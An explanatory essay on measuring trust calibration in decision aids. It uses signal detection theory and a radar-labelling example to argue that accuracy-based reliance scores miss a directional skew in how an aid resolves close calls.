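# Why accuracy-based measures of trust calibration miss decision aids that lean one way

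## What calibrated trust and a directional skew are

Suppose a computer system at a military command post labels each contact, a radar return that may be an aircraft, ship or missile, as hostile or not hostile. A duty officer reads the label and decides whether to warn, intercept, fire or wait. The labels are usually right, but month after month, the system labels most contacts hostile when the evidence is thin or conflicting.

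Such a system is a decision aid, which recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes aids that sort cases into two classes as the most widely used kind, with examples in flight decks, industrial control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment. Researchers have asked since the 1980s how far operators should trust such aids. Their usual answer is that trust should be "calibrated", meaning that it should match what the aid can do. Whether a calibrated officer would notice what happens to the doubtful contacts depends a good deal on how one defines "what the aid can do".

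### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much later work uses, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so an officer who acts on the aid's label relies on the aid, whether or not they trust it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

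People can rely on automation too much, which the field calls misuse, or too little, which it calls disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

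Lee and See describe three properties of trust that protect against both failures. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If an officer's trust hardly changes when a good aid replaces a poor one, it has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the labels for fast jets more than those for small boats, and one whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust the aid less while heavy rain clutters the radar and more once the rain clears.

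All of this compares an amount of trust with an amount of capability, and Lee and See meant capability broadly. They say trust can rest on the automation's performance (what it does), its process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). They list reliability, or how often the aid's output is right, as one item under performance, alongside predictability and ability. In their scheme, an aid that resolves doubtful contacts by a rule the commander never approved would have a fault of process, even if its output were usually right.

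### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between kinds of wrong label, which a reliability percentage counts alike. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, for example by asking subjects to report whether a faint tone had sounded, but it applies to any task that involves telling two kinds of case apart. By convention, the rarer kind that somebody needs to catch is called the "signal", and the other is called "noise". In the command post, hostile contacts are the signal, and each label has one of four outcomes.

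| | Aid labels it hostile | Aid labels it not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact is hostile** | Hit | Miss |
| **Contact is not hostile** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates describe the whole table. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile contacts that the aid labels hostile. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-hostile contacts that the aid labels hostile. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

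The theory assumes that the judge reduces the evidence on each case to one number. For a radar aid, this might be a score based on speed, heading and the lack of any reply to an identification request. Hostile contacts score higher on average than other contacts, but the two groups' scores overlap. The judge answers "yes" whenever the score exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Lowering the cutoff increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires reducing the overlap, through a better radar or more information about each contact.

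The theory therefore measures two components of performance separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the neutral point, where a score is equally likely under either distribution. Both come from H and F through the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The value of z is zero for a proportion of one half, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones.

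d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of .9332 and a false-alarm rate of .3085. The corresponding z values are 1.50 and −0.50. Subtracting gives d′ = 2.00, so the averages of the two groups lie two standard deviations apart. Adding them, halving and changing the sign gives c = −0.50. The negative value means a readiness to say yes: the cutoff lies half a standard deviation below the neutral point. A judge at the neutral point would have c = 0, and a judge who held out for stronger evidence would have a positive c. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the reading, so it is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

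d′ and c separate sensitivity from criterion cleanly only if the scores in both groups are normally distributed and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal spread as particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than plain yes/no answers. Still, d′ and c are designed to separate the two, while cruder measures are not. The proportion of correct answers, which is what most people mean by accuracy, mixes sensitivity and criterion.

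### Close calls and directional skew

A close call is a case whose evidence leaves competent judges divided or near indifference. Its score falls roughly in the overlap, near the point where the answer changes. The choice of criterion mainly affects these cases. If someone moves the cutoff from the neutral point to half a standard deviation below it, only contacts whose scores lie between the two positions change label. A bomber on an attack heading is still labeled "hostile", and an airliner on its filed route still isn't.

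A directional skew is a consistent lean in how an aid resolves close calls, measured against the authorised threshold. That threshold is the level of evidence for acting that the responsible people have chosen, given the consequences of each kind of error. The skew has to be measured against it because an aid that readily labels contacts "hostile" may be doing what the commander wants. A commander who fears one missed missile far more than several needless alerts has reason to set a low threshold. In Douer and Meyer's account of the theory, the best criterion depends on how common signals are and on the value of each of the four outcomes.

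A negative c is therefore not enough to establish a skew. Suppose the commander has authorised a threshold that corresponds to c = −0.50. An aid at −0.50 then has no skew, while an aid at zero, though unbiased in the theory's terms, leans towards "not hostile". If nobody has set a threshold, one can still describe where the aid's cutoff lies, but one cannot measure a skew without a threshold to compare it with.

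Unlike random errors, which tend to offset one another over many contacts, skewed errors add up. Sensor noise, for example, can raise a doubtful contact's score on one sweep and lower it on the next, flipping its label and producing errors on both sides of the authorised threshold. Skewed errors fall on the same side each time, so the imbalance becomes clearer with more contacts, provided someone examines them together.

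Low accuracy and a directional skew are different faults. An aid with a poor radar has a low d′ and makes many mistakes in both directions, but its cutoff may still be where the commander wants it. If the radar is excellent but the cutoff is too low, the aid makes few mistakes, and most of them may be false alarms. The first aid needs better information, and the second needs a different setting. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from industry. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

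A simple count of errors also doesn't show whether an aid is skewed. If harmless contacts far outnumber hostile ones, an aid with its cutoff at the neutral point will produce more false alarms than misses because it has many more chances to do so. The rates H and F correct for this because H is divided by the number of hostile contacts and F by the number of harmless ones.

Calculating either rate requires knowing whether each contact really was hostile. A known correct answer for each case is called item-level ground truth, and the share of recommendations that match it is per-decision accuracy. Signal detection measures use item-level ground truth differently from a simple percentage correct, but they need it just as much.

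### How trustworthiness became a reliability percentage

Research on calibrated trust developed around machines whose correct behaviour was seldom in dispute. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1980s, when users of early computer aids often followed clearly wrong advice and researchers worried about the safety of nuclear power plants. In 1987 Muir proposed a model for calibrating a user's trust in decision aids. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. Lee and Moray used the broader term "capability" that same year, but experimenters mostly worked with the narrower idea of reliability.

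Experimenters can easily set a system's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust, and found that most manipulated the system's capabilities, usually by varying its reliability. One experiment gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. In another, each participant used a system whose reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then zero. To judge calibration, researchers most commonly checked whether people found the more reliable system more trustworthy than the less reliable one. As Wischnewski and her co-authors point out, this comparison cannot show whether people trust either system too much.

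Military research took the same approach. Most of the military studies in that survey used screening tasks, which are similar to labelling contacts. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 defence study in which Wang and co-workers tested whether information about reliability helped people use a combat identification aid. Participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than those who did not.

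One exception in the survey was the study by Huang and colleagues, which varied the type of error, showing participants false negatives as well as weaker and stronger false positives. Many trust questionnaires also distinguish performance, process and purpose, as Lee and See did. But Wischnewski and colleagues found that few authors analysed the three separately, so even where the data allowed a wider view of trustworthiness, the published result was often a single level of trust compared with a level of reliability.

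Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace this habit to its original setting, where the problem was to help operators in workplaces and industry decide when to rely on their tools. They argue that comparing perceived with actual trustworthiness presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the outputs are correct. A laboratory has such an oracle because the experimenter wrote the answer key, and a factory often has one because a pump either fails or keeps running. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems like these, but they object that researchers applied it to medical diagnosis, law enforcement and financial investment without examining whether its assumptions still held.

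## The case for scoring each decision against a known answer

Benk and Sokol's objection applies where nobody can establish the correct answer, but researchers can establish it in many settings. A navy can run its aid on recorded radar tracks from an exercise in which the organisers know the identity of every contact. A hospital can compare the reading of a scan with a later biopsy. Researchers can then mark each recommendation and each final decision right or wrong, and count how often the person followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice.

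Questionnaires can't supply these counts. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people can express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, whether or not they rely on it appropriately. Overall accuracy can't supply the counts either. If an officer and an aid together label 86 per cent of contacts correctly, the remaining errors may come from accepting wrong labels or from overruling right ones. Case-by-case scores separate these two kinds of error, which call for different training. Because the scores are all proportions of right and wrong answers, a team studying radar operators can in principle compare its results with those of a team studying radiologists.

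### Why researchers score case by case

Early definitions of appropriate reliance were based on average performance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites Wang and co-workers (2008), who judged reliance by its effect on results. If the automation is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 50 per cent, Wang's group would have the person always rely on the automation.

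Schemmer and colleagues accept that rule for random errors. If an aid's mistakes follow no pattern, nobody can spot them in advance, and the best policy is to go with whichever party is right more often. But if the errors are systematic, a person may learn to recognise the cases in which the aid tends to fail. They can then overrule it in those cases, follow it in the others, and do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore want people to judge each recommendation separately.

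A directional skew is a systematic error, so an officer could in principle learn to discount an aid's "hostile" labels when the evidence is weak. Defenders of case-by-case scoring therefore have some reason to think it covers skewed aids as well as unreliable ones.

The simplest case-by-case measures are over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they reject. Both ignore what the person thought before seeing the advice, a weakness that Schemmer and colleagues set out to repair. Suppose the aid wrongly labels a fishing boat hostile and the officer sends a warning. If the officer had already taken the boat for a threat, the label only confirmed their mistake. If they had thought it harmless, the label changed their mind. Both cases count equally as over-reliance, although the aid caused the error only in the second.

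To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide once, see the advice, and then decide again, a procedure called the judge-advisor system that comes from research on human advice. They leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, because such a case doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves.

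### Two ratios and a worked example

Suppose an officer labels 200 contacts, sees the aid's label for each, and then gives a final answer. The officer's first label matches the aid's on 150 contacts, and both are wrong on 10 of those. When they agree, the officer always keeps the shared label. They disagree on the other 50, and because there are only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right each time.

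| | Officer switches to the aid's label | Officer keeps their own label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right, officer's first answer wrong** | 24 (correct AI reliance) | 6 (incorrect self-reliance) | 30 |
| **Aid wrong, officer's first answer right** | 12 (incorrect AI reliance) | 8 (correct self-reliance) | 20 |

Each row yields one ratio. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 study that reuses Schemmer's measures, spells them out term by term. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row in which the person moves to the correct advice:

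relative AI reliance = 24 / 30 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row in which the person holds on to their own correct answer:

relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 0.40

A perfect user would score 1 on both. This officer makes good use of the aid's correct labels but defers to it too easily when it is wrong.

A second officer faces the same contacts, makes the same first judgments and also switches 36 times, but on all 30 contacts where the aid is right and only 6 where it is wrong. This officer's relative AI reliance is 1.00 and relative self-reliance is 0.70. Counting only how often each officer deferred to the aid would make the two look identical. Scoring each decision against the known answer shows that the second officer is much better at choosing when to defer.

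The paired ratios have already revealed a possible drawback of a popular remedy, having the aid explain its recommendations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that listed the influential features of a case with explanations that showed similar examples. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent higher with examples than with features, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the examples appear to have helped people accept good advice while making them less likely to resist bad advice.

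*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar on a different task. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between good and bad advice. People may simply have become more willing to agree with the aid, which improves the overall score whenever the aid is right more often than the person.

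### How well could anyone have done?

A pair of ratios doesn't show how much better the officer could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a benchmark for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which responds to a contradiction in earlier experiments. Teams of people and AI systems often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on it too little, yet most of the errors came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

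Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the aid from whether they follow it in the right cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who knows, for any given evidence and pair of answers, how likely the person and the aid each are to be right. Comparing real people with this ideal takes four scores:

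- The **baseline**, R₀, is what one would get by always following the aid or always following the person, whichever does better.
- The **benchmark**, R, is what the rational decision-maker would get by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The **constrained benchmark**, Rᵐ, is what the rational decision-maker would get if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did.
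- The **observed score**, B, is what the real person got.

The gap between benchmark and baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers. The shortfall of a real person then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose the first officer earns one point for each correct final label and, for simplicity, that the evidence would always show an ideal judge whether the officer or the aid was right. The aid alone gets 170 contacts right and the officer alone gets 160, so the baseline is 170. The ideal judge scores 190, missing only the 10 contacts on which both are wrong. If that judge had to follow the aid in 36 disagreements, as the officer did, they would follow it in the 30 where it is right and 6 where it is wrong, and score 184. The officer scores 172. Of the 20 points available above the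 baseline, the officer gains 2, loses 6 by deferring too often (a reliance loss of 0.30) and loses 12 by deferring on the wrong contacts (a discrimination loss of 0.60). Telling this officer to be more sceptical in general would address only the smaller loss.

An ideal judge's performance is harder to estimate in real data, because each case may present slightly different evidence. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats the experiment's data as the whole truth, and a lower one, which groups similar cases together.

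Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each. Bansal and co-workers asked people to answer law-school admission questions with AI advice and suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge gained little from consulting them, which made the task a poor test of teamwork. In the third experiment, Fogliato and co-workers asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination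 loss than those who saw the advice from the start.

The framework also addresses a complaint about judging decisions by their outcome. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time on a certain type of contact, an officer with no better information should follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong. A simple count of over-reliance would record those cases as the officer's errors. Guo and colleagues instead compare the officer's decision with what a rational person would have done on the same evidence, which Fok and Weld call a "strategy-graded" rather than "outcome-graded" approach.

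A commander could also weight the scoring by type of error, for example by penalising a missed missile a hundred times as heavily as a needless warning. Neither of Schemmer's ratios allows for such weights. Of all the measures here, the decision-theoretic one comes closest to the idea of an authorised threshold, provided that someone has chosen the weights and the answer key is right.

### Which measures researchers use

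Raees and Papangelis looked at how far the field has adopted these ideas. From 729 search results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments, published since 2018, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Most used several measures.

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
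| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the advice) | 8 |
| Switch fraction (how often people move to the advice after disagreeing) | 8 |
| Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement | 5 |

Twenty of the 22 had people decide before they saw the advice, so researchers have largely accepted Schemmer's argument for a first decision. Raees and Papangelis note that agreement and switch fractions cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, as the example of the two officers illustrates. They also found more attention to over-reliance than under-reliance. None of the formulas they list distinguishes a wrong "yes" from a wrong "no".

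The promised comparison across studies has taken longer to achieve, partly because "over-reliance" has several meanings. The review itself contains two. One counts every wrong final decision that follows wrong advice, including cases where the person was wrong to begin with. By that definition, the first officer over-relies on 22 of the aid's 30 wrong labels, or 73 per cent. The other counts correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, as a share of all disagreements with the aid, which gives 12 out of 50, or 24 per cent. Counting only the disagreements in which the aid was wrong gives 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A reader who compared papers without checking how each calculated over-reliance could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in behaviour.

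The samples also limit comparison. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a working system. Raees and Papangelis doubt that a measure taken from novices on an unfamiliar task carries over to specialists with something at stake. Researchers could fix these problems and still score decisions against a known answer, for example by agreeing on their denominators and recruiting duty officers.

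### Does experience correct trust?

The measures rest on the claim that people who use an aid for long enough will find out how good it is. On this view, they will come to trust an overtrusted aid less and an undertrusted one more, so calibration problems should shrink with practice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth question to measure how far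 people had adjusted.

The third and most demanding of their four experiments had 420 participants, all psychology undergraduates. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose whether the assistant was helpful or unhelpful, whether the participant saw the correct answer after each question, and whether they held a conversation or saw a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer, so everyone who gave way switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

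| Share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | Assistant helpful so far | Assistant unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to follow an assistant with a good record about three times as often as one with a bad record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The unhelpful assistant persuaded 48 per cent of people and the helpful one 38 per cent, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback gave the same result on questions that people felt unsure about, where they followed helpful assistants 90 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 89 per cent.

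Participants without feedback had some ability to judge an argument on its merits. When the assistant argued against their view in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81 per cent of its true answers and only 48 per cent of its false ones. But resisting a bad argument did not make them warier of the assistant that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it only when they see evidence of error.

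The defenders can still make a narrower claim, that experience corrects trust when somebody promptly supplies the right answers. Jones and colleagues doubt that this happens often outside the laboratory. People tend to ask for advice about things they don't know, the outcome may arrive late or depend on much more than the advice, and some questions never get a clear answer. For example, a duty officer who turns away an aircraft of uncertain identity may never learn what it was.

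The top row of the table also shows that people with calibrated trust can still rely on advice inappropriately. Participants who had feedback and a helpful assistant trusted it, and it was reliable. But on the fifth question, where the assistant was wrong and they had been right, two thirds of them followed its advice, giving a relative self-reliance of about 0.33. Relative self-reliance was 0.79 among those with feedback and an unhelpful assistant. The helpful assistant's deserved good reputation left people more exposed to its one bad recommendation. Case-by-case scoring has the advantage of revealing this problem, which a comparison of average trust with average reliability would have missed.

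### What people learn from an aid that leans

Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right but not the direction of its errors, and their questions had no common "yes" side towards which it could lean. An aid's skew is harder to learn than its accuracy. Suppose that 25 of the 30 wrong labels an officer's aid gives in a month are false alarms. Even with feedback on all 200 contacts, the officer sees 170 confirmations and 30 corrections, and has to remember which way the corrections went. An officer who correctly learns that the aid is usually right, but nothing more, will miss the skew.

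One experiment did vary the direction in which the aid leaned. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical infection that resembles flu in its early stages. Each participant used two versions of a screening aid, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if a developer collected records during an outbreak. Participants made a first diagnosis from ten unspecific symptoms, saw the aid's advice and then diagnosed again. The researchers then calculated Schemmer's two ratios.

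People might respond in two ways to advice that kept naming the same disease. They might grow suspicious of it, which von Felten and colleagues thought could make good advice harder to tell from bad. Or they might start diagnosing dengue more often themselves. The second danger is greater for people who neglect base rates, which means giving too little weight to how common each disease is. Colds were the most common of the three diseases and dengue the least, but someone who ignored base rates would diagnose all three about equally often. An aid that favoured dengue could then push them further from the truth.

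Von Felten and colleagues report that the imbalanced aid disrupted people's ability to rely on it appropriately, while using the balanced aid improved that ability over time. They also found that the aid's lean and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were a small sample of lay people. Imbalanced training data also tends to make an aid less accurate on new cases, so some of the disruption may have come from lower accuracy rather than the lean itself. Even so, the result counts against the hope that people will notice a one-sided aid and correct for it.

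Glickman and Sharot found that biased AI systems and biased people can amplify each other's biases in judgments of emotion, motion and other people. Following that study, von Felten and colleagues tracked answers from trial to trial, because they had noticed that repeated use of the aid might alter the diagnoses people made before seeing its advice.

Such a change would undermine the paired ratios, which depend on the first decision as a record of what the person thinks unaided. The first officer wrongly gave way on 12 contacts. If, after some months, they had absorbed the aid's readiness to see threats, their first answer on 10 of those 12 might also be "hostile". The officer and the aid would then agree on those 10 contacts, which would drop out of the calculation. That would leave ten disagreements in which the aid is wrong, and the officer would stand firm in 8 of them. Relative self-reliance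 would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, although every final label would be the same as before. The older measure of over-reliance would stay at 22 out of 30 because it includes cases where both were wrong from the start, but it can't show that the aid changed the officer's mind.

To detect such a shift, von Felten and colleagues also counted how often participants named each disease before and after the advice, and compared the counts between the two aids. These counts can show a drift towards dengue across many answers, even if no single diagnosis is scored as right or wrong.

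### Splitting the score by type of case

Defenders of case-by-case scoring can draw a good reply from Lee and See's idea of specificity. An officer who trusts the aid more for some craft than for others might likewise trust its "not hostile" answers more than its "hostile" ones when the evidence is thin. If trust should vary in this way, researchers should calculate the ratios separately for each type of case.

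The first officer's 50 disagreements might divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid says "hostile", officer says "not hostile"** | 15 | 17 |
| **Aid says "not hostile", officer says "hostile"** | 15 | 3 |

Overall, the aid is right in 30 of 50 disagreements, so an officer who knew only that would lean towards accepting its label. The officer can do better by treating the two labels separately. When the aid's label is "not hostile" and the officer disagrees, the aid is right 83 per cent of the time, so the officer should usually give way. When its label is "hostile", it is right 47 per cent of the time, and the officer's own view is at least as good. Like any raw count of errors, this imbalance does not prove a directional skew. But the officer can use it to decide which labels to doubt, and a researcher could go on to check the error rates against the authorised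 threshold.

Splitting the score leaves fewer cases in each group. Only three of the cases in this example are wrong "not hostile" labels, so a single contact would change relative self-reliance for that group by a third. Splitting further, by weather or type of craft, would soon leave groups with no errors. Someone also has to think of separating the labels by direction, and the answer key has to be reliable for the doubtful contacts as well as the obvious ones. If those conditions hold, a defender of this kind of scoring can concede that a pooled score hides misplaced trust and still argue that the remedy is a finer score against the same key.

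## Why the direction of errors drops out of the score

Even if the navy eventually learns the true identity of every contact, including the doubtful ones, and an evaluator correctly marks every label right or wrong, those marks don't record the direction of the errors. That information is lost before anyone chooses a formula for the score.

### What the marks leave out

Raees and Papangelis list the patterns underlying reliance measures in a table of eight rows. Each case gets a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect on the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision, so there are eight possible patterns. Researchers disagree about what to call the patterns and which ones matter. Schemmer's ratios ignore four of them, while a scheme by Cabitza and co-workers, meant to show how far a technology dominates its users, names all eight. In each scheme, the score comes from counting how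 many cases show each pattern.

Suppose the officer recognises an incoming missile, but the aid labels it not hostile and the officer accepts the aid's label. On another contact, the officer recognises a fishing boat, but the aid labels it hostile and the officer again accepts the label. Both contacts have the pattern 1, 0, 0. If the evaluator replaced the missile's record with a second fishing boat's, every count would stay the same, and so would every score calculated from the counts. The officer in the earlier example would have the same relative self-reliance whether the 12 contacts on which they wrongly accepted the aid's label were all missiles or all fishing boats.

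Replacing a missile with a boat changes the traffic as well as the errors, but the errors can also change direction while the traffic and the score stay the same. Suppose the aid labels both a missile and a boat "not hostile", so it is wrong about the missile and right about the boat. Someone then lowers its cutoff, and it labels both "hostile". It is now right about the missile and wrong about the boat. A false alarm has replaced the miss, but the aid is still right about one of the two.

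Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, give a general version of this argument for scores based on the numbers of hits (TP), false alarms (FP), misses (FN) and correct rejections (TN). They ask which scores stay the same when any number of hits become correct rejections, or any number of false alarms become misses:

f(TP, FP, FN, TN) = f(TP + δ₁, FP − δ₂, FN + δ₂, TN − δ₁) for all δ₁ and δ₂

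They prove that a score has this property if and only if it depends only on the total right, TP + TN, and the total wrong, FP + FN. Any score that depends only on these totals has the property, because the exchanges don't change them. The converse follows from setting δ₁ = TN and δ₂ = FP, which puts all the correct answers in one cell and all the errors in another, so the score can depend only on the two totals. Because the number of cases is fixed, any such score is accuracy on a different scale.

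Brogueira and Figueiredo consider this property an advantage for some problems. Their example is causal discovery, in which a program decides which of two variables causes the other. Whether the right answer is "the first causes the second" or the reverse depends on the order in which the variables are listed, so a good score shouldn't depend on it. "Hostile" and "not hostile" are not interchangeable in this way, because confusing them can make an officer either fire on a fishing boat or let a missile through.

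The argument does not apply to the previous example, because grouping the officer's 50 disagreements by the aid's label restored the aid's answer, which the three marks omit. A commander's weights for different errors also restore this information. Without an addition of this kind, better formulas and more reliable keys will not make the score reflect the direction of errors.

### A thousand contacts

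The argument so far assumes that misses and false alarms are exchanged one for one. A real change of cutoff seldom does this exactly, so accuracy could still fall when an aid leans. To see how far, suppose that two aids each label 1,000 contacts. Both get 98 per cent of the 900 clear contacts right. The other 100 are close calls, and half of them are hostile. The commander regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and has authorised a neutral threshold, c = 0.

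Both aids have the same sensitivity on the close calls, a d′ of about 0.51, which is low because the evidence is poor. The even-handed aid has its cutoff at the authorised threshold. The skewed aid has its cutoff at c = −0.59. With Φ for the function that turns a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion (the reverse of z), the two rates are:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

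| | Even-handed aid | Skewed aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on close calls | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| False-alarm rate on close calls | 40.0% | 63.2% |
| Misses | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| False alarms | 20.0 | 31.6 |
| Close calls labelled hostile | 50.0 | 71.6 |
| Close calls labelled correctly | 60.0 | 58.4 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 contacts | 94.2% | 94.0% |

The fractions are averages over many batches of 1,000. The skewed aid makes half as many misses as the even-handed one but more than 1.5 times as many false alarms. It labels nearly three quarters of the doubtful contacts hostile, when only half of them are. Its overall accuracy is 0.16 percentage points lower than the even-handed aid's.

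Some other popular scores do no better. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, is often recommended when one kind of case is much rarer than the other. On these close calls the two kinds are equally common, so it equals plain accuracy. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) identifies the F₁ score, widely used in machine learning, as a measure that treats the two classes differently. Its formula is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). On the close calls, F₁ is 0.60 for the even-handed aid and 0.66 for the skewed one, so an evaluator who relied on it would prefer the skewed aid. If that aid leaned equally far towards "not hostile", its F₁ would be 0.47. F₁ therefore depends on the direction of errors, but it rewards leaning towards "hostile" regardless of what the commander has authorised.

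### Why accuracy barely moves

Lowering the cutoff from 0 to −0.59 changes the label on 21.6 of the close calls, all from "not hostile" to "hostile". Of these, 10.0 are hostile, and the aid used to miss them. The other 11.6 are harmless, and the aid now gets them wrong. The gains almost cancel the losses, so the aid gets only 1.6 fewer labels right overall.

The new right and wrong answers nearly cancel because the cutoff started at the neutral point, where a contact is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. Relabelling the contacts just below that point as hostile therefore makes about as many answers right as wrong. Further down, more of the relabelled contacts are harmless, so accuracy starts to fall. But with a d′ as low as 0.51 it falls slowly, because the two groups overlap almost everywhere.

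The formulas show the same thing. When half the close calls are hostile, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, and the share of hostile labels is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

accuracy = ½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

share labelled hostile = ½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(−d′/2 − c)]

Changing the sign of c merely swaps the two terms in the first formula, so accuracy is the same for a lean in either direction. It has its maximum at c = 0, where its slope is zero. Writing φ for the height of the normal curve, one can approximate what happens near that point:

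loss of accuracy ≈ (d′/4) φ(d′/2) c² ≈ 0.049 c²

change in share labelled hostile ≈ −φ(d′/2) c ≈ −0.39 c

For c = −0.59, these approximations give a loss in accuracy of 1.7 percentage points and a rise in hostile labels of 23 points, close to the exact values of 1.6 and 21.6. The loss depends on the square of c and the lean on c itself, so small skews are even harder to detect from accuracy than large ones. An aid with half the skew, at c = −0.295, would label 61.2 of the 100 close calls hostile and lose only 0.4 of a correct label. That is about half the excess in hostile labels but about a quarter of the loss in accuracy.

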